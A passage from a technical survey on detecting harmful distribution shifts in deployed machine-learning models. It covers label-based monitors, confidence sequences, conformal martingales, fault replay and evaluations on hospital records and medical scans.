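This test works for any model class because each label compares f directly with the correct answer. The number of errors depends only on the sample size and Q(E). The test works even if H doesn't contain g, no critic could express the failure, the features don't reveal the shift, or the labelling rule has changed. It requires a random sample and correct labels. A hospital that can review only the cases its doctors found interesting doesn't have a random sample and can't easily correct for that.

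Ten labels are enough to detect only large losses in accuracy. If the error rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the same test has a power of 7 per cent. Reaching a power of 80 per cent, with a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, takes about 170 labels.

An operator who can't afford to label every batch could label only the batches that a domain classifier flags. In Example A, this would catch the harmful shift about 94 per cent of the time and correctly identify the benign one as harmless. But it would miss any shift that the domain classifier misses, including most changes in the labelling rule.

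### Monitoring with a stream of labels

Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. If f's error rate stays at 5 per cent and the operator tests ten labels every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 45 per cent.

Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas solved this with confidence sequences, and the error-estimator monitor is a version of their method that does not use deployment labels. Their monitor calculates an upper limit on f's error rate on P and a lower limit on f's average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If the upper limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and the lower limit at most a 20 per cent chance of ever being wrong, then the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 25 per cent. This guarantee requires no assumption about the model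 class or the kind of shift.

Averaging over the whole period makes the monitor slow to react to a sudden failure. If f's error rate is 5 per cent for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 20 per cent, the average takes another 500 steps to reach 10 per cent.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, speed up this monitor by adding unlabelled inputs. A second model guesses the labels, and the monitor estimates the current error rate as

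L + η · (U′ − L′)

Here L is f's error rate on the labelled inputs. U′ and L′ are the error rates f would have on the unlabelled and labelled inputs, respectively, if the second model's guesses were correct. The weight η controls how much the guesses count.

The labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, so U′ and L′ have the same expected value and the bracket is zero on average. The estimate is therefore right on average, however bad the guesses are. Good guesses make it less noisy because they show whether the labelled inputs happened to be unusually easy or hard.

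In Example A, suppose each step brings one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. If the second model used the true interval, the best choice of η would give the average error over all 16 inputs. If the second model were a threshold from H that agreed with f, U′ and L′ would both be zero and the estimate would depend only on the label. A restricted class can therefore delay this monitor's detection of the shift, but can't prevent it.

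Zhang and colleagues prove that the method has the same false alarm guarantee as the label-only monitor, as long as η depends only on earlier data. They tested it with one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per step.

| Task | Error passes the limit | Alarm with guesses | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

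On the images, a monitor that uses no labels, and relies on an assumption much like the one about mistaken flags, never raised the alarm in the period tested. Compared with using labels alone, adding the second model's guesses saved a modest 40 labels on the images and 30 on the questions. A better second model helped more, and with GPT-4.1 guessing the answers, the alarm on the questions came at about step 450.

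These delays are long partly because the monitor has to guard against false alarms indefinitely and partly because the error rate rose gradually. Most of the experiments allowed a 25 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter cap would make the delays longer still. The guesses can also lengthen the delays, because they widen the range of values that the estimate can take, which loosens the limits. They save time only if they reduce the noise enough to compensate.

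### Betting against an unchanged world

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses labels to check whether f's errors have become surprising. It does this with conformal test martingales, which turn each new label into a bet.

The monitor scores each labelled example by how badly f predicted it. A new example's p-value is roughly the share of older scores that are at least as large as its own, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An unusually bad prediction gives a p close to 0.

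An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on small p-values. Each example multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, and an alarm is raised if the total reaches 100. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the test runs.

In Examples B and C, every prediction on Q is wrong and every source prediction was right, so p is always close to 0. The money then grows by almost half with each label and passes 100 after 12 labels. In Example A, where only half of the predictions are wrong, passing 100 takes about 26 labels.

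This basic version reacts to any change in the scores, and the gambler can also bet on large p-values, so it may raise the alarm when f improves. Prinster and colleagues therefore weight the older scores. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the monitor trains a domain classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become and sets the weights to match. The p-values are then evenly distributed under covariate shift if the weights are correct.

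Assuming an unchanged world therefore means assuming that the labelling rule is fixed and the weights are right. A further technical condition, that each new example may depend on which examples came before but not on their order, holds automatically here. Earlier versions of the paper left this condition out of the general theorem, and the team found the omission while using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory.

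In a survey of medical spending, f's prediction intervals contained the true value more often after a mild change in who was in the data. The basic martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one correctly did not. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, the weighted martingale also detected changes in the labelling rule much faster than the label-only monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale: average delay | Label-only monitor: average delay |
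|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 labels | 537 labels |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 labels | 603 labels |
| Superconductors | 173 labels | 803 labels |

The martingale is faster partly because its task is easier. It tests for any unexpected pattern in the scores, while the other monitor has to establish that the average error is above a limit.

The weights can also hide a harmful drop in accuracy. If Example A is changed so that 2 per cent of the source inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 3, the predictor f is wrong on 1 per cent of P and still wrong on 50 per cent of Q. Correct weights would count only the source inputs above 1, half of which f gets wrong, so the weighted source error rate would match the error rate on Q. Once the monitor had adapted, its guarantee would limit the chance of an alarm to 1 per cent.

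This is consistent with the design of WATCH, which is meant for systems that give a range of possible answers and can widen that range when more errors are expected. An operator whose system always gives a single answer should also look at the weighted error rate, which would be 50 per cent here.

The second martingale, which monitors the inputs, helps to diagnose an alarm. If both martingales react, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main one reacts, the labelling rule has probably changed, though this conclusion is less certain because the second martingale may have been too weak to detect a change in the inputs.

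### Replaying the change on old data

Sometimes an operator has no new labels but knows what went wrong. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) use this knowledge to recreate the new conditions on old labeled data.

One case is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will leave. If many customers suddenly seem to have stopped listening, they may have lost interest, or a database fault may have replaced their listening records with zeros. The recorded inputs could look the same in both cases, but a faulty record doesn't make a customer more likely to leave.

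Reweighting old data suits the first case. It gives inactive customers more weight and assumes that they leave as often as inactive customers used to. Optimal transport suits the second case, because it matches new records to similar old ones and uses the old records' labels. The table gives each method's average error in estimating F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's warnings that are right with the share of leavers it finds.

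| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records became zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changes happened, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore handle the two changes separately. They use system logs to identify the fault and apply it to the labelled old records. They then reweight those records to match the new customers, using only the features that the fault did not affect, and count f's mistakes.

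On the streaming data with missing records, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone and 13.5 for assuming no change. Across 12 other datasets with missing records, the figures were 1.7, 2.6 and 3.4 points. Leest and colleagues introduced the faults themselves and gave the method correct information about them, so errors are likely to be larger in real use. When they introduced four faults at once and hid some of them from the method, its estimates were worse but still useful.

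The method assumes that the old data cover the new conditions, that customers with the same unaffected features otherwise behave as before, and that the faults can be identified from the logs. The first assumption fails in all three constructed examples. Because f is correct on every source input, the estimated error rate is zero however those inputs are weighted.

Replaying a fault can create inputs that P never contained, which reweighting cannot do. Suppose the shift in Example B came from a software update that reversed the sign of x2 in the records. An operator who found the update in the logs could reverse the sign of x2 in the old data and keep the old labels, which depend only on x1. The predictor would then be wrong on every record, as it is on Q.

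Some failures can't be explained from the logs, however. In a 12-week trial on the streaming data, the model's performance fell sharply in week 8, and the estimate missed the drop. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled from the previous week, and Leest and colleagues could not establish why. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so an operator relying on the estimate would have had no warning for more than a month.

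## Evidence from hospital records and scans

With hospital data, unlike the constructed examples, nobody can check whether the true rule belongs to H. There may be no exact rule for whether a patient will die, because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M's guarantees hold only when a fixed function assigns the labels, so those guarantees don't strictly cover a model that predicts deaths. Researchers can still run a detector on old records with the outcomes hidden, then use the outcomes to check whether the alarms coincided with real drops in accuracy.

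### Deaths on general medicine wards

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on data from GEMINI, a Toronto-based research programme that collects hospital records. The data covered more than 200,000 general medicine patients from seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient, including age, sex, diagnoses, and test results from the first 48 hours. A neural network predicted whether each patient would die within 14 days. D3M monitored the network in batches of 200 patients, with a target false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

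| | Passing time | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the shift | Natural | Constructed by the researchers |
| Training patients | Admitted up to mid-2017 | Aged 18 to 52 |
| Test patients | Each half-year from 2018 to 2021 | Mixtures of ages 18 to 52 with 0 to 100% aged over 85 |
| Death rate | 3.0 to 4.5% | 0.8% in the younger group, 7.8% in the older |
| Change in AUC | Little or none | Clear fall as the share of older patients grew |
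| Alarms | Few from D3M, more from the deep-kernel and Mahalanobis tests | From every method |

One sentence in the paper's appendix has the two results swapped, with the first shift as the harmful one. This is presumably a mistake, because the main text and plots match the table.

The first experiment is more realistic because the patients really did change over those years, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model still worked, so a benign shift apparently caused the extra alarms from the other two tests. A small drop in performance could have gone unnoticed, though, because only about 218 patients died in the last half-year, and an AUC of around 0.85 would therefore have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

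Nguyen and colleagues conclude that D3M is as selective as a hospital would need. It raised alarms for the harmful shift and not for the benign one, but the two shifts also differ in size. Age is one of the features, so a single threshold on age separates every new patient in the second experiment from the training patients. A detector that was merely insensitive would also ignore gradual changes and react to a group of patients over 85. A large benign shift and a small harmful one would be a much better test.

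D3M may also have been responding to the average predicted risk of death in each batch, a simpler quantity than disagreement. At the temperature used here, the chance that a sampled label differs from the predictor's answer is one minus the predictor's confidence. Deaths are rare, so that answer is probably survival for nearly everyone, and one minus the confidence is then the predicted risk of death. The alarm would then depend mostly on the average of that risk. The death rate changed little between half-years but was almost ten times as high in the oldest group as in the youngest. A predictor that correctly assigned a higher risk to older patients would have triggered the same alarm. Plotting the average predicted risk next to D3M's alarms would show how much D3M adds.

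### Scans and separately trained encoders

A network that diagnoses scans has an encoder that turns each image into features. An earlier section explained why a shift can be invisible in those features. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with medical images. They compared detectors that use the diagnostic model's outputs or encoder with detectors that use a separately trained encoder.

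| Images | Diagnostic task | Changes in the inputs | Size of each new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA chest X-rays | Signs of pneumonia | Share of women | 100 to 1,000 images |
| PadChest chest X-rays | Pneumonia | Share of women, mix of two scanners | 100 to 1,000 images |
| EMBED mammograms | Breast density | Mix of six scanners | 50 to 250 exams of four images |
| Retinal photographs | Diabetic eye disease | Mix of three source collections | 100 to 1,000 images |

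The researchers also varied how common each diagnosis was. They used real scans but constructed all the shifts by choosing which scans went into each batch. They repeated every test 200 times.

The output test, a form of black box shift detection, detected fewer than 5 per cent of the changes in the share of women, no more than false alarms alone would produce. With 250 mammogram exams, it detected 25 per cent of the scanner changes, while tests on the features of any trained encoder detected at least 80 per cent.

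The choice of encoder also affected detection. When the share of women in the RSNA data fell from 44 to 25 per cent, a test on the diagnostic model's features missed the change even with large batches. Encoders trained without labels did much better, detecting on average 85 per cent of the changes in the share of women with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. One of the best was trained only on ordinary photographs, so a hospital may not need to train its own encoder.

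The images and the statistical test stayed the same, so the difference must come from the features. This is good evidence that training an encoder for diagnosis can hide a change from a detector. But the test used only the 32 directions in which the features varied most, so the diagnostic encoder may have kept information about sex in the other directions.

When the rate of disease changed, the output test worked best, and tests on features detected fewer than half of the changes on average. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined the output test with a separate encoder. With 1,000 images, the combination detected over 80 per cent of cases for nearly every shift. False alarms stayed near 5 per cent, except on the mammograms, where they were somewhat higher.

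Roschewitz and colleagues left out domain classifiers because these need training for every new batch. This omission is unfortunate because Berens, Baumgartner and Koch (2024) had tested them on models for diabetic eye disease in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, that study found both domain classifiers and output tests more accurate than tests on features.

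#### How much harm the missed shifts could do

Roschewitz and colleagues don't report whether any of the shifts reduced accuracy, so some of the misses may have been correct. If the model's error rate stays the same within each sex, reducing the share of women from 44 to 25 per cent changes the overall error rate by

0.19 × (error rate for men − error rate for women)

If the model's error rate is 5 percentage points higher for men than for women, this shift raises the overall error rate by about 1 point. A 5-point rise would require a 26-point gap between the sexes. So failing to detect the shift will seldom matter much, and a detector that always flags it will mostly raise unnecessary alarms. A scanner that wasn't in the training data could reduce accuracy far more, but these experiments only changed the mix of scanners already in the data.

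An operator can still use the alarms to help choose a remedy. After detecting a shift, the method estimates the new rate of disease and resamples the old scans to match it. If the features of the old and new scans no longer differ, it attributes the shift to the disease rate. An operator can often correct for this by adjusting the model's probabilities. If the features still differ, the images have changed, and the method compares the outputs to check whether the disease rate changed as well. With 1,000 images, the method identified changes in disease rate 95 per cent of the time and mixtures of both changes 85 per cent of the time. It has no category for a changed labelling rule, such as a new definition of pneumonia, and would not detect one that left the scans unchanged.

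### Chest X-rays during the first wave of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a naturally occurring shift and measured the predictor's performance. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. The predictor checked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One detector used the predictor's 14 outputs, another used features from a separate encoder, and a third used both.

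For the natural shift, Kore and colleagues compared samples of 500 images from different months. The combined detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed. They conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect changes in the inputs. This is true, but the shift that the detector flagged was benign as measured by the AUC.

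But the AUC may have missed some harm. The model had no label for COVID-19, so its score could stay high even if the model didn't help recognise the new disease. The labels came from software that extracts findings from radiologists' reports, and a new disease may change how radiologists write. Averaging can also hide losses. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of two hospital sites, the averaged scores moved by less than 3 per cent, but the scores for some individual findings moved more.

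In the constructed shifts, they replaced part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from a single group of patients. The AUC again stayed fairly stable in most cases. The combined detector needed very different amounts of replacement for different groups:

| Group added | Original share | Part of the sample replaced before detection | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 6% | 5% | 10.7% |
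| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 30% | 73.4% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 69.9% |

Kore and colleagues found these differences puzzling. They arise partly because adding patients from a group that is already common changes the mix less. In percentage points, the shift towards older patients was only about 2.4 times as large as the shift towards younger ones, although it took six times as much replacement. But this can't fully explain the differences. Outpatients made up only 19 per cent of the original sample, so adding them should have changed the mix more, yet the detector was better at detecting extra inpatients.

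Here the predictor's outputs were nearly as sensitive as the combination, whereas in the experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues the outputs didn't reveal changes in sex at all. Fourteen findings probably describe a patient more fully than a single diagnosis does. The separate encoder was also of a different kind, trained to reconstruct images. A separate encoder isn't always better, so a hospital should test the one it plans to use.

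Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the combined detector picked up the increase in male patients once 40 per cent of the sample had been replaced, but with 500 its results never came close to significance. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and a harmful shift would affect many patients in that time.

### When alarms and losses coincide

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its developers suddenly switched the test images to ones from a different scanner manufacturer, age group or hospital department, and the model's AUC fell each time. A drift test based on a random forest, a collection of decision trees, clearly detected the changes in manufacturer and age group, but its result for the change in department was borderline (p = 0.05).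 The test raised no alarm on comparison images without a shift. The alarms therefore coincided with real losses in AUC, but like the Detectron's benchmark, the study included no benign shifts that could have revealed needless alarms.

A fair test of the detector in a working hospital needs patient outcomes from periods without alarms as well as periods with them. If staff review only the alarms, they learn how many were false but not how many drops in accuracy the detector missed. The test also needs many patients. At a death rate of 3.5 per cent, a batch of 200 patients contains about seven deaths, so an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.09. Pooling 20 batches reduces this to about 0.02.

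The labelled patients must also represent the current patient mix. Kore and colleagues warn about hospitals that keep sampling in old proportions. Suppose a model is wrong about 10 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients used to be 90 per cent men. If the mix reverses, the true error rate rises from 11 to 19 per cent, but the monthly check still gives 11 per cent.

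### Why a detector missed a loss

If a replay shows that performance fell but the detector raised no alarm, researchers can repeat the test with larger batches to find out whether the original batch was too small. If power stays near the false alarm rate, more patients probably won't help, and researchers can try a richer model class or another encoder on the same data. If the new detector raises an alarm, the old one was at fault, although this doesn't establish whether its class lacked a suitable critic or training failed to find it.

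They can also check whether outcomes changed for similar patients. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use labels from before and after a shift to split the loss into two parts. Let e(x) be the predictor's old error rate for patients with record x, and e′(x) its new one. The rise in the overall error rate is

[average of e on Q − average of e on P] + average of (e′ − e) on Q

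The bracket is the part due to a different mix of patients, and the last term is the part due to different outcomes for patients with the same records. Suppose a model's error rate was 5 per cent for patients under 65 and 15 per cent for older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The new mix alone raises the overall error rate from 7 to 11 per cent. If the measured rate is 14 per cent, changed outcomes account for the other 3 points. Singh and colleagues also test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any sizeable subgroup, because the average loss can be small even when one subgroup's loss is large.

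This calculation needs source patients who resemble the new ones. In GEMINI's age experiment, the model was trained on no patients over 52, so its error rate for people over 85 can't be measured from the source data. Without that rate, it's impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the change in the mix of patients and how much from a change in how the records relate to death.

Even with plenty of similar patients and every outcome known, researchers may be unable to tell whether the last term comes from a change in the labelling rule or from information the detector lacked. Suppose smokers die more often, but smoking isn't recorded. If more smokers arrive, deaths rise among patients whose records look the same, and this is counted as a change in outcomes even though the underlying rule may not have changed. A detector with access to smoking histories might have raised the alarm,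 but no critic that uses only the existing records could have done so, however rich its class.
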